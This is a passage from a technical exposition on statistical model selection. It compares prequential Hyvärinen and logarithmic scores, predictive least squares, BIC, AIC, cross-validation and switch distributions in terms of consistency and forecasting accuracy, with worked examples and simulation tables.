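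Later papers still treat the general question as open. Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, write that consistency has been proved for well-specified linear regressions and non-nested comparisons, but is "only a conjecture" for other nested cases. They prove a log n preference for the smaller model, but for a criterion that does not use one-step-ahead forecasts. Bian, Chan and colleagues (July 2026), in *On a fast consistent selection of nested models*, also call the nested case unclear and propose a different criterion for it.

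Bian and colleagues give polynomial regressions and autoregressions as examples where consistency is unclear. This is too pessimistic for polynomial regressions with normal noise of known variance, because Dawid and Musio's calculation applies to them. Their doubt is fair for autoregressions, because the calculation relies on the scaled forecast errors being independent normal draws once the parameters are fixed. In an autoregression they are not, since the regressors are earlier observations.

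### A simpler model that is slightly wrong

Dawid and Musio also found a case in which the prequential score selects a false model in the long run. Suppose that a larger model is true and a smaller one has the right variance but slightly wrong means. The errors in the means worsen the smaller model's score, but having fewer coefficients to estimate improves it. The improvement is larger if the sum of the squared errors in the means grows more slowly than (p₁ − p₂) σ² log n, where p₁ now refers to the larger, true model.

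A small change to the running example produces such a case. Let the observations come from N(0, 1), and let the free-mean model be the true one. Its rival has no unknown parameter and forecasts N(a/√i, 1) for observation i, where a is a fixed number. The rival is wrong at every step, but its error shrinks. On average, the rival leads by

(1 − a²) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

If a is less than 1, the false model's lead grows without limit. With a = 0.5, it averages 5.6 after 1,000 observations, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If a is greater than 1, the free-mean model eventually wins.

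Dawid and Musio say that the log Bayes factor, by contrast, favours the true model whenever the squared errors sum to infinity. The sum is infinite in this example, but the Bayes factor also favours the false model. With the prior N(0, 1) on θ, the average log Bayes factor favours it by 2.0 after 1,000 observations, and this margin grows like ½(1 − a²) log n.

The contradiction disappears because the statement covers almost every true mean, but not zero. For any other true mean, the rival's squared errors grow in proportion to n, and both methods reject it. A continuous prior gives the single value zero a probability of zero. Dawid and Musio's general consistency result has the same limit. If the prior density is positive everywhere, their argument shows that the score selects the right model for almost every parameter value, so isolated exceptions are still possible.

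It is also hard to call the selection bad, because the false model wins by forecasting better. At observation 1,000, the false model with a = 0.5 misplaces the mean by 0.016, while the free-mean model's estimate is typically off by about 0.032.

Dawid and Musio did not pursue the case in which the true model and the false model have the same number of coefficients. The log n terms then cancel, so the outcome depends on smaller terms that their calculation ignores.

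### Counts

None of the theorems covers count data, so the evidence here comes from simulation. When Dawid and colleagues compared the Poisson and negative binomial models, the true model's average lead grew linearly, the pattern the first theorem gives for continuous data when only one model is true. Neither model contains the other, so the simulation does not test the log n conjecture.

Some choices were still wrong after 1,000 observations because the Poisson and negative binomial models are hard to tell apart. The negative binomial closest to a Poisson distribution with mean 10 has the same mean and a variance of 11.2 rather than 10. A rough calculation suggests that the logarithmic score would also choose wrongly in about one such dataset in ten.

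Dawid and colleagues also give formulas for scoring the total count once, instead of scoring each observation in turn. Although the total contains all the information about the unknown parameter in either model, its score cannot distinguish the models under the usual improper priors. Both models then give a total of t a predictive density proportional to 1/t, so their scores are identical whatever the data.

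Shao and colleagues built another rule for counts by replacing the derivatives in the Hyvärinen score with differences between neighbouring values. They applied it to 41 pairs of red kangaroo counts made in New South Wales between 1973 and 1984. They compared three nested models, which described the population as a random walk, a random walk with a growth rate, or a random walk with a growth rate that falls as the population rises. Both the logarithmic score and the new rule selected the plain random walk. When they made the prior on the growth rate ten times wider, the marginal likelihood of the second model fell by a factor of ten, while any change in the new score was too small to distinguish from simulation error. The example is evidence that the rule is robust to vague priors, but it cannot test consistency because nobody knows which model, if any, generated the counts.

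## Is one-step-ahead scoring the only route to consistent selection?

Several methods select consistently using the whole dataset at once, with no one-step-ahead forecasts. Shao and colleagues' statement that the prequential framework "is also necessary for consistency" is therefore false for model selection in general. It does hold between the two ways of using the Hyvärinen score that they compared, because the batch total keeps choosing an unnecessary parameter in about one dataset in six.

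The simplest of them is a small change to the batch score. With a known variance, that score ranks models by R/σ² + 2p, where R is the residual sum of squares and p is the number of coefficients. Replacing the 2 with log n gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). In the running example, BIC selects the free-mean model only if nx̄² exceeds log n. When the true mean is zero, this happens in 3.2 per cent of datasets of 100 observations and 0.24 per cent of datasets of 10,000.

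The penalty per parameter does not have to be logarithmic either. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, calls a criterion AIC-like if this penalty is the same at every sample size, and BIC-like if it grows without limit but more slowly than n. According to Ding and colleagues, any penalty that tends to infinity gives the same consistency as BIC. *Strong consistency* is stricter. It requires that, with probability one, the criterion selects the right model at every sample size from some point on. For that, the penalty must exceed 2 log log n, because nx̄² keeps rising to about that level as n grows. The Hannan–Quinn criterion uses a penalty just above this threshold, which is only 5.3 at a million observations, so it would still wrongly choose the free mean in about 2 per cent of datasets of that size.

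### Adding up squared errors

Sequential scoring penalizes extra parameters by an amount that grows with the sample size, even though its formula has no explicit penalty term. Statisticians first worked this out for squared errors. Jorma Rissanen proposed the squared-error method in *Order estimation by accumulated prediction errors* (1986), and it is known as *predictive least squares* or *accumulated prediction error*. For each observation, the analyst fits a regression to the earlier observations, predicts the new one and squares the error. The analyst then selects the model with the smallest total squared error.

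This is a prequential score in the sense used so far. Määttä and Roos point out in *Robust Sequential Prediction in Linear Regression with Student's t-distribution* that the total ranks models exactly as the logarithmic score does when every forecast is normal, centred on the prediction, with the same fixed variance. The Hyvärinen score of those forecasts gives the same ranking, since with a fixed variance it is a multiple of the squared error plus a constant. In the running example, the cruder forecaster makes such forecasts, announcing N(x̄ᵢ₋₁, 1).

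Write eᵢ for the error in predicting observation i, and dᵢ for the leverage of that observation among the first i. When observation i arrives and the analyst refits the regression, the residual sum of squares rises by (1 − dᵢ)eᵢ². The squared prediction error is therefore that rise plus dᵢeᵢ². Adding up from observation m + 1, the first one that every model can predict, gives

sum of eᵢ² = Rₙ − Rₘ + sum of dᵢeᵢ²,

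where Rₙ is the residual sum of squares after n observations. The first part measures fit and the last is the penalty. For the observations 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0, the free-mean model's squared errors are 0.64 and 0.81, which add up to 1.45. The residual sum of squares accounts for 0.86 of this, and the penalty for the other 0.59. The zero-mean model has a total of 1.09 and wins.

Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, used this split to find out how the method behaves in large samples. Schmidt and Roos, in *On the Consistency of Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*, restate the result for a model with k coefficients:

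sum of eᵢ² ≈ Rₙ + k(σ² + ξ) log n.

Here σ² is the noise variance, and ξ is the extra squared error per observation if the model omits a regressor that matters. Such a model is rejected because its Rₙ is larger by an amount proportional to n. If two models both contain the truth, ξ is zero for both and their residual sums of squares differ by a bounded amount, so for large n the penalty of σ² log n per extra coefficient favors the smaller model. Dividing the criterion by σ² gives R/σ² + k log n, which is BIC.

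The main condition is that the averages of the regressors' squares and products converge to a positive definite matrix, so no regressor fades away or becomes a linear combination of the others. Määttä and Roos cite Wei's theorem that this is enough for strong consistency. The formula with log n also requires the regressors to stay bounded and the averages of their fourfold products to converge.

Hemerly and Davis (1989) proved in *Strong Consistency of the PLS Criterion for Order Determination of Autoregressive Processes* that predictive least squares (PLS) eventually selects the true order of an autoregression if the analyst knows an upper limit on that order. This answers part of the doubt that Bian and colleagues raised about the Hyvärinen score. With plug-in normal forecasts of fixed variance, the score ranks autoregressions as squared error does, so the theorem applies. The theorem doesn't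 cover the Bayesian version, whose forecast variance changes from step to step.

Predictive least squares is consistent, but it can perform poorly in small samples. Määttä and Roos simulated regressions with ten candidate coefficients and between 100 and 200 observations, and recorded how highly each criterion ranked the true set of regressors. BIC did best overall. When all ten coefficients mattered, predictive least squares was clearly the worst. Its first forecast from the largest model uses ten coefficients estimated from only ten observations, and because errors are squared, one very bad forecast can dominate the total. Määttä and Roos then replaced the normal forecasts with Student t forecasts, whose heavy tails reduce the penalty for such errors, and the ranking usually improved. The new criterion selects the same model as the old one in large samples.

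### Cross-validation and the size of the training set

Leave-one-out cross-validation also scores forecasts of observations that the model has not seen, but it is inconsistent. Jun Shao proved this for linear models in *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993). He showed that leave-one-out is equivalent to AIC in large samples, and that holding out a share of the data that tends to one as the sample grows fixes the problem. Yang (2008) notes that generalised cross-validation, a quicker substitute for leave-one-out, is also inconsistent.

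The running example shows where the condition comes from. Suppose the analyst trains on t of the n observations, scores the squared errors on the rest and averages over every possible split. Working out the averages, we find that the free-mean model wins when

nx̄² > s² × (n/t + 1),

where s² is the sample variance, which is close to 1 here. Ding and colleagues give the same figure, n/t + 1, as the charge per parameter in general linear models. For leave-one-out it is about 2. If the analyst always trains on half of the data, it is 3, and the chance of wrongly choosing the free mean stays at 8.3 per cent however many observations there are. The error rate goes to zero only if n/t grows without limit. The training set must grow too, because a nonzero mean θ wins in the long run only if θ² exceeds 1/t. An analyst who always trained on ten observations would never settle on a mean of 0.3.

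A larger sample can therefore make cross-validation worse at choosing the right model. Ding and colleagues simulated a regression with two regressors that matter and one that doesn't. They began with 20 training and 80 validation observations and repeatedly added 50 to each. The table compares the share of 1,000 runs in which they chose the right model with the share that the threshold above predicts.

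| Observations | Training observations | Right model chosen | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 70 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 300 | 120 | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| 400 | 170 | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| 500 | 220 | 92.5% | 93.0% |

Both the training and validation sets grew, but the share of data used for training rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so the penalty for the useless regressor fell from 6 to 3.3.

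In *Prequential Analysis*, Philip Dawid gives a different explanation of the problem with cross-validation. A model scored on the data used to fit it looks too good, an effect he calls substitution bias. Cross-validation avoids this, but he argues that an indirect form of the bias remains, because two observations can help to forecast each other. If both happen to be large, each improves the free-mean model's forecast of the other, so leave-one-out counts the coincidence twice, while prequential scoring counts it once.

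The size of the training set relative to the whole determines the penalty for an extra parameter, and that penalty determines whether selection is consistent. Double counting, in which two observations help to forecast each other, is real but does not separate the consistent methods from the inconsistent ones. A single split in which the first half of the data forecasts the second, with no updating, has no double counting. Yet when the true mean is zero, it selects the free-mean model in 35 per cent of datasets at every sample size, more than twice the error rate of leave-one-out. Jun Shao's repaired version of leave-one-out is consistent even though pairs of observations still forecast each other in different splits.

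### A multiplier instead of forecasts

Bian and colleagues use the Hyvärinen score itself without any sequential forecasts. They fit each model to all the data by choosing the parameter values with the lowest total Hyvärinen score, and then reverse the sign of the average score, so that higher is better. There is no prior, so the problem of the arbitrary constant does not arise. Like any measure of fit to the data used for fitting, this average can only improve as the model grows. They therefore multiply it by a factor C(n, k) that depends only on the sample size and the number of parameters k:

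criterion = n^(−k/n) × (minus the average Hyvärinen score).

They prove that the method is consistent for a finite sequence of nested models under two conditions on the factor. C(n, k) must tend to 1 for every k, and for any k₁ larger than k₂,

n × log[C(n, k₁)/C(n, k₂)] must tend to minus infinity.

The first condition deals with models that are too small. Their average score converges to a worse value than the true model's, and a factor close to 1 cannot reverse that. The second deals with models that are too large. Before the factor is applied, n times the log of such a model's criterion exceeds the same quantity for the smallest true model by an amount whose distribution converges as n grows. The factor n^(−k/n) subtracts log n from this quantity for each extra parameter, which eventually outweighs any such gain. The AIC-like variant, with the factor exp(−2k/n), subtracts only 2 per parameter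 and fails the second condition. It is consistent if the true model is the largest candidate, but otherwise it may not be.

In the running example, the first factor selects the free mean when nx̄² exceeds about log n, and the second when nx̄² exceeds about 2, so they reproduce BIC and AIC respectively. The Hyvärinen score depends on the units of the data, so adding a fixed amount to it would have a different effect in metres than in centimetres. Multiplying by a factor avoids this.

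To test the method, Bian and colleagues simulated autoregressions on three past values, with noise whose density has no convenient normalising constant. The candidate models used between one and ten past values. The table shows how often each criterion selected the true order in 100 runs. The last column shows results for an earlier criterion that estimates from the data how much each model overfits.

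| Observations | Factor n^(−k/n) | Factor exp(−2k/n) | Earlier criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 22 | 57 |
| 3,000 | 81 | 28 | 71 |
| 5,000 | 88 | 29 | 74 |

The earlier criterion does about as well as expected of AIC, which should find the true order about 73 per cent of the time when there are seven larger candidates. The fixed factor does much worse than AIC because of the noise. With normal noise, a useless coefficient brings an average gain of 1, which a penalty of 2 usually exceeds. For the noise in this simulation, evaluating Bian and colleagues' limiting formula numerically gives an average gain of about 2.3. The fixed factor therefore favours useless coefficients on average, and with 5,000 observations it chose the largest order in 20 of the 100 runs. The growing factor subtracts 8.5 per coefficient at that sample size, which exceeds the larger gain in most datasets.

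A second simulation is harder to interpret. With cubic polynomial regressions, the same noise and 5,000 observations, both factors found the true degree in 97 runs out of 100, although the theory predicts that the fixed factor should fail here too. The numerical optimiser may not have fitted the larger models properly. The paper's analysis of fuel consumption in 392 cars shows that this can happen. A sixth-degree polynomial contains every quadratic, so its best fit cannot be worse, but its reported criterion is 13 per cent lower than the quadratic's, and the factor explains only 2 per cent. Any criterion looks better than it is when large models lose because they were badly fitted, so the theorem is better evidence for the method than this simulation.

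The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates is true. If the data in the running example have a variance above 2 and both models assume a variance of 1, the average that the factor multiplies is negative. Shrinking a negative number toward zero raises it, so the penalty becomes a reward and the criterion always selects the free mean. The prequential Hyvärinen score also fails when the variance is above 2.

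### Who counts the parameters?

BIC and the multiplier require the analyst to state how many parameters each model has. The sequential total does not need this count because its penalty comes from the model's early errors. Schmidt and Roos use an identity that shows what the penalty in the sum of squared errors depends on instead. In this identity, 1 − dᵢ is the ratio of two successive determinants of XᵀX, the matrix of sums of squares and products of the regressors. Since later leverages are small, the leverages add up to about the logarithm of the determinant of XᵀX, apart from a constant.

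With k well-behaved regressors, the determinant grows like nᵏ, and the penalty is the familiar k log n. The penalty can differ when the regressors are not well behaved. If an analyst predicts each value of a random walk from the previous one, the model has one coefficient, but the sum of squares grows like n² instead of n. The penalty should then be 2 log n in units of the noise variance. *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors* reports that Wei had proved this. BIC's penalty would be log n. Selection can be consistent with either penalty, but the sequential one reflects how quickly the data determine the coefficient, without anyone having to work out that rate in advance.

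An explicit formula can also select consistently. Wei proposed one based on the Fisher information, which shares most of the large-sample properties of predictive least squares and avoids some of its difficulties in small samples. So for regressions, a penalty that grows with the sample size doesn't require sequential forecasts. Sequential scoring is more useful when the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's flexibility, as with the two volatility processes discussed earlier.

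### When the model behind the forecasts is wrong

The automatic penalty depends on the kind of forecast. When the model is false, a Bayesian forecaster's logarithmic penalty is still ½ log n per parameter, but a plug-in forecaster's penalty is multiplied by c, the true variance divided by the variance in the model's closest distribution. Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij report in *Following the Flattened Leader* that Grünwald and Kotłowski had proved that no better estimator can bring this factor back to 1, because the problem is forecasting with a member of the model at all.

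This distorts comparisons between models with different variances. A geometric distribution with mean 8 has variance 72, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean has variance 8. The Poisson model's penalty is therefore nine times the usual one when the data are geometric, and the geometric model's penalty is a ninth of the usual one when the data are Poisson. In both cases, the plug-in total is biased towards the geometric model. Kotłowski and colleagues found this bias in simulations with data from each model, and it grew with the sample size. The plug-in criterion was among the worst of the five they compared.

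Their remedy is to flatten each forecast slightly, lowering its density near the estimate and raising it further away. For a normal model with variance 1, the flattened forecast after n observations has a variance of about 1 + 1/n, close to that of the Bayesian forecast. They prove that flattening restores the penalty of ½ log n per parameter if the outcomes are bounded, or if they are independent draws from one distribution with four finite moments. In the simulations, flattening removed most of the bias when the data were Poisson, though the Bayesian forecasts were still somewhat more reliable.

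In nested regressions, however, the factor c is useful. Suppose the data come from N(0, 4), while the zero-mean and free-mean models both assume variance 1. The extra variance makes nx̄² four times larger on average, which unduly favours the free-mean model. The plug-in penalty is also four times larger, which offsets this, and with 1,000 observations predictive least squares chooses the free-mean model in fewer than 1 per cent of datasets. The Bayes factor with a prior standard deviation of 1 keeps its penalty at ½ log n and chooses the free-mean model in 19 per cent. Flattened forecasts have the same ½ log n penalty, so an analyst who adopts them to compare Poisson and geometric models loses this correction in regressions.

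## Does the consistently selected model also forecast best?

The true model, which a consistent method eventually selects, may not give the best forecasts at the sample size an analyst has. Suppose the data have variance 1 and a true mean of 0.1. With 50 observations, the zero-mean model is off by 0.1, while the free-mean model's estimate is typically off by 0.14. The zero-mean model, though false, forecasts better until about 100 observations.

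### What consistency costs

An analyst selects one of the two models and then forecasts the next observation as either zero or the sample mean, depending on the model selected. The avoidable part of the squared error is (forecast − θ)², where θ is the true mean. The table gives this error as a multiple of 1/n, its average when the analyst always uses the sample mean. AIC again selects the free mean when nx̄² exceeds 2, and BIC does so when it exceeds log n. The "worst θ" is the true mean for which the method does worst at that sample size.

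| Observations | AIC, θ = 0 | AIC, worst θ | BIC, θ = 0 | BIC, worst θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.027 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.003 | 7.7 |

If the true mean is zero, BIC's avoidable error almost disappears as the sample grows, but its worst case keeps getting worse. The true mean at which BIC does worst is 0.23 with 100 observations and 0.0034 with a million, both close to the cut-off where BIC changes its choice. Near that cut-off, BIC often forecasts zero when the sample mean would do better. The prequential Hyvärinen score has the same weakness because its threshold also grows like log n.

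A method is *minimax-rate optimal* if its worst-case error stays within a constant factor of the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. AIC is minimax-rate optimal here, but BIC is not. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent selection method is minimax-rate optimal in regression. Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by the model's posterior probability instead of selecting one model, is not minimax-rate optimal either. Statisticians call the conflict between consistency and minimax-rate optimality the *AIC–BIC dilemma*.

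In the running example, no constant multiple of 1/n bounds the worst-case avoidable error of a consistent method. When θ = 0, such a method selects the zero-mean model with probability tending to one. Now let the true mean be δ/√n for a fixed δ. Data with this mean are so similar to zero-mean data that the method still selects the zero-mean model with probability tending to one. (This property is called *contiguity*, and *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) discusses its use in proofs of this kind.) The forecast of zero then has an avoidable error of δ²/n, and δ can be as large as we like.

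*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a version of this conflict outside regression, for mixture models where the analyst has to choose between one component and two. An AIC-like rule achieves the minimax rate there, while the worst-case error of BIC and similar rules exceeds that rate by an unbounded factor.

In Yang's theorem, the truth can change with the sample size. If the truth stays fixed, a method can meet a weaker goal called *asymptotic efficiency*, which means that its avoidable error approaches that of the best candidate as the data grow. BIC is efficient when a candidate with finitely many parameters is true, and AIC is efficient when the truth is more complicated than every candidate. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) gives a method that uses the data to decide which situation applies and then chooses BIC or AIC. This method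 is efficient in both situations.

When every candidate model is false, a consistent criterion can select the worse forecaster however much data there is. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* constructs pairs of regressions that fit almost equally well, with a likelihood ratio that stays bounded as the data grow. BIC and every other criterion whose penalty grows with the sample size then select the smaller model, although the larger one predicts new data better.

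### The catch-up phenomenon

A cumulative score can also favour a model that is no longer the better forecaster. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) demonstrated this in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, using the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared a first-order Markov chain, which forecasts each character from the previous one, with a second-order chain, which uses the previous two. Both models had uniform priors on their unknown probabilities.

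In a text with 64 distinct characters, the second-order chain would have to learn a separate probability distribution for each of 4,096 pairs of characters, compared with 64 distributions for the first-order chain. The first-order chain forecast better for roughly the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total logarithmic penalty was about 40,000 bits lower (using base-2 logarithms). The second-order chain forecast better after that, but its total penalty stayed higher until about 310,000 characters, so for some 210,000 characters the Bayes factor favoured the model that was forecasting worse.

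The same thing happens in the running example. If θ = 0.1, the free-mean model has the lower expected Hyvärinen score for each new observation after about the hundredth. By then its cumulative score is 4.2 worse on average, so, as calculated earlier, it takes the lead only at about observation 715.

### A forecaster that may switch

Bayesian model averaging does not solve the problem, because it assumes that the same model is the right one to use at every sample size. Van Erven and colleagues instead put a prior on whole strategies, such as "use the first-order chain for 100,000 characters and the second-order chain from then on". They call the resulting mixture of strategies the *switch distribution*.

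The probability that the mixture gives the data is at least any one strategy's prior probability times the probability that this strategy gives the data. The mixture's total penalty therefore exceeds the best strategy's by at most the negative logarithm of that strategy's prior probability. Suppose the prior halves with each additional switch, gives switching time t a probability of 1/(t(t + 1)), and gives model k a probability of 1/(k(k + 1)). For the strategy that switches once, at 100,000 characters, the bound is then about 39 bits, and this strategy saves about 40,000 bits. In the experiment, the switch distribution began to follow the second-order chain almost as soon as that chain became the better forecaster.

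To select a model, the analyst picks the one with the highest posterior probability of being in use for the next forecast. Van Erven and colleagues prove that this choice is consistent if the models remain mutually singular after any initial run of data and the prior probability of strategies that keep switching is at most a constant multiple of the prior probability of stopping. A prior that falls geometrically meets the second condition. Like Dawid and Musio's general consistency argument, the result holds for all parameter values except a set with prior probability zero.

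Van Erven and colleagues also prove a forecasting result for data from a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1, where each model is a histogram with a different number of bins. The best possible worst-case total penalty, beyond that of the true density, grows like n^(1/3), and the switch distribution achieves this rate. Earlier work suggests that the penalty for Bayesian averaging is larger by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), though van Erven and colleagues had no formal proof. Always using n^(1/3) bins also achieves the best rate, but it is inconsistent. For example, with a million observations from a uniform distribution, it uses 100 bins when one is correct.

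This does not contradict Yang's theorem. Van Erven and colleagues add up the errors over all forecasts while the truth stays fixed, whereas Yang looks at the error of a single forecast and allows a different θ at each sample size. Van Erven and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why the results are compatible, but they have not proved it. In the running example with θ fixed, a consistent method that wrongly uses the zero-mean model loses θ² per forecast until it detects θ after roughly (log n)/θ² observations. The loss adds up to about log n, the same order as the total loss from always estimating the mean. The forecasting results of van Erven and colleagues also concern the whole mixture, and they leave open whether selecting a single model by switching achieves the same rates.

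*Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) changes the standard instead, by taking the worst case over the sample size as well as over the true distribution. For the normal mean, the best achievable rate then rises from 1/n to (log log n)/n. The switch distribution achieves this rate and is strongly consistent. BIC is still too slow, with a rate of (log n)/n. At a million observations, log log n is 2.6 and log n is 13.8. An analyst who wants the usual 1/n rate still has to choose between that rate and consistency.

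Some Bayesians objected that the *Dorian Gray* result shows the models or priors are wrong and need replacing. Under the average of the two Markov chains, the probability that the switch distribution would beat that average by 40,000 bits is at most 2^(−40,000). Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but answer that analysts often have to forecast with models they know to be wrong.

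### Scoring only the late forecasts

Leaving out the early losses is a simpler way to stop them from dominating the total. Ing studied this for time series in which each value depends on all earlier values, so that every finite autoregression is false and the best number of past values to include grows with the sample. His criterion is predictive least squares, with losses counted only after the first fraction δ of the n observations.

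A model with k coefficients and noise variance σ² has an estimation error of about kσ²/i when it forecasts observation i. Averaged over the forecasts from nδ to n, this comes to

(kσ²/n) × log(1/δ)/(1 − δ).

The next forecast uses all the data, so its estimation error is only kσ²/n. The criterion therefore overstates the error that each coefficient adds by a factor of log(1/δ)/(1 − δ), which approaches 1 as δ approaches 1. The overstatement is largest when scoring starts early, because the first forecasts then use much less data than the next forecast will.

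Starting the scoring late makes it harder to identify a true finite model. In the running example with a zero mean, let m = nδ and let x̄ₘ be the mean of the first m observations. The free-mean model is selected when nx̄² − mx̄ₘ² exceeds about log(1/δ). As δ approaches 1, this threshold shrinks faster than the typical size of the random difference, so the probability of selecting either model is close to one half.

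| Share of data before scoring starts | Overstatement of estimation error | Chance of wrongly selecting the free mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.56 | 8% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 35% |
| 99% | 1.005 | 43% |

These large-sample error rates do not fall as n grows. Consistency requires δ to tend to zero, so that the early forecasts count.

The δ needed for efficiency depends on how quickly the influence of past values fades. If the coefficients shrink exponentially, any fixed δ is enough, and δ can even fall like 1/log n. If they shrink only like a power of the lag, δ must tend to 1, but slowly, because scoring only the final forecast would make the choice depend on a single random error. Ing's condition is that 1/(1 − δ) grow more slowly than the square root of the best number of past values. AIC also does well in this setting, and Ing and Wei (2005) had already proved in *Order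 Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes* that it is efficient for forecasting the continuation of the observed series.

Ing also proposed a hybrid that does not require knowing in advance which case applies. The analyst runs a BIC-like criterion twice, on an early part of the series and on all of it. If both runs select the same order, the analyst uses that order. Otherwise, the analyst uses the order that AIC selects. The two runs eventually agree if the true order is finite, but almost never agree if it is infinite. Ing proves that the hybrid is efficient in all the cases above.

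He tested the methods on 5,000 simulated series per setting, in which each value depended on the previous value and the previous random shock. The table shows AIC's avoidable forecast error divided by each method's for series of 1,000 observations, so a figure above 1 means the method beat AIC. The hybrid's early part had about 117 observations.

| Weight on previous value, previous shock | Start after 14% | Start after 45% | BIC | Hybrid |
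|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0 | 2.33 | 1.27 | 4.07 | 2.65 |

Only the last row has a true model of finite order, and there BIC's avoidable error was a quarter of AIC's. With a strong dependence on the previous shock, BIC's error was 50 per cent larger than AIC's. The "late" start after 45 per cent comes from a formula that tends to 1, but so slowly that it is still far from that limit at any realistic sample size.

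Economists face the same problem when they rank models by simulated out-of-sample forecasts, as they often do. Inoue and Kilian compared this practice with information criteria in *On the selection of forecasting models* and proved that it is inconsistent for nested models if each forecast uses a rolling window of recent data whose length is a fixed share of the sample. Inoue, Rossi and Jin prove in *Consistent Model Selection* that it becomes consistent if the window grows more slowly than the sample, at a suitable rate. With a window of w observations, estimating an unnecessary mean adds about 1/w to each of n − w squared errors, for a total penalty of n/w − 1. As with the training set in cross-validation, this penalty grows only if w becomes a vanishing share of n. But the analyst then judges the models by forecasts from far less data than the final forecast could use.

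Selection may matter little if the relationships in the data change. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports that when a break occurs after the sample ends and the analyst must also forecast the explanatory variables, the break accounts for most of the error and selection has almost no effect.

### Is consistency worth wanting?

Grazian and colleagues doubted that consistency is a compelling aim because it does not help anyone choose a scoring rule or interpret a score difference. They added that a method that is consistent in one form but not in another may deter users. Dawid and Musio replied that they do find consistency compelling, but that this is probably a personal matter.

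Van Erven and colleagues defend consistent selection on the grounds that scientists often want to know whether an outcome depends on a particular variable at all, and that some variables really are irrelevant. They are responding to people who argue that the true distribution is never among the candidates, so analysts should use AIC or leave-one-out cross-validation and aim only for good predictions. AIC's fixed error rate is a serious defect for deciding whether a variable matters, but a minor one for forecasting, because the error from estimating an unnecessary coefficient shrinks like 1/n.

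Dawid and Musio's other defence, that it is natural to select the model that has predicted best so far, is less persuasive for forecasting. At 200,000 characters of *Dorian Gray*, the first-order chain had predicted better up to that point, but the second-order chain was by then giving better forecasts. Dawid and Musio themselves warned that past success is not an infallible guide. Van Erven and colleagues credit Dawid with suggesting in 1992 that the analyst select whichever model is best at the current sample size and expect that choice to change.

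### An example from air-quality forecasting

*Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) measures how often the test method changes which model wins. The paper compares three models at each of 425 European and 365 US monitoring stations, using daily records of PM10, the airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The models are persistence, which repeats a recent value; SARIMA, a seasonal time-series model; and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

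They evaluated each model in two ways. In the static split, they fitted it once, on the first 75 per cent of the data before the test period. In the rolling-origin evaluation, they refitted it every month on the data up to that point. Both evaluations scored forecasts for one to seven days ahead, made at the start of each month over the last two years of the record. The rolling evaluation is close to a prequential score that starts late, after at least 60 per cent of the record.

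Monahan and da Silva compared the two rankings using a measure that is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if unrelated and 2 if reversed. They also counted the stations where the winning model changed at four or more of the seven horizons. As a baseline, they made small changes within each evaluation, moving the end of the static training period by one or three months and the rolling refits by 15 days.

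| Comparison | Ranking change, Europe | Winner changed, Europe | Ranking change, US | Winner changed, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static against rolling | 0.801 | 35.3% | 0.772 | 31.5% |
| Rolling, refits moved | 0.230 | 4.9% | 0.237 | 6.3% |
| Static, training end moved | 0.072 | 0.8% | 0.065 | 1.2% |

The static split's models may have been out of date, because their training data ended about 637 days before the test period at the median European station. When Monahan and da Silva trained them up to the test period, the ranking change fell only from 0.801 to 0.773. At 520 traffic and industrial stations outside the main analysis, the winner changed in 23.1 per cent of cases.

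Many of these reversals involved models that performed almost equally well. A test of equal accuracy found a significant difference at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and the rankings changed less at those stations than elsewhere. The study also cannot show which evaluation selected the better forecasting model, because the two years of test data ended the record and no later data remained for testing the selected models.

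Adding candidates made the choice less stable. With nine models instead of three, the winner changed between the two evaluations at 60.2 per cent of European stations and 67.4 per cent of US ones, and moving the rolling refits by 15 days changed the winner at 22.8 per cent of the European stations.

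## How much does the order of the data matter, and what can be done about it?

Rearranging a dataset can change which model the prequential Hyvärinen score selects. Three observations, two zeros and a 2.5, are enough to show this. The zero-mean model forecasts N(0, 1) each time and scores −2 on each zero and 4.25 on the 2.5, so its total is 0.25 in any order. The free-mean model has a flat prior, so it scores 0 on the first observation, and its later forecasts depend on the earlier observations.

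| Order | Second observation | Third observation | Free-mean total | Selected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2.5 | N(0, 2) scores −1.000 | N(0, 1.5) scores 1.444 | 0.444 | Zero mean |
| 0, 2.5, 0 | N(0, 2) scores 0.563 | N(1.25, 1.5) scores −0.639 | −0.076 | Free mean |
| 2.5, 0, 0 | N(2.5, 2) scores 0.563 | N(1.25, 1.5) scores −0.639 | −0.076 | Free mean |

The zero-mean model wins if the 2.5 comes last, and the free-mean model wins if it comes first or second. The free-mean model also wins on its average over the three orders (0.097) and its batch score (0.167), neither of which depends on the order.

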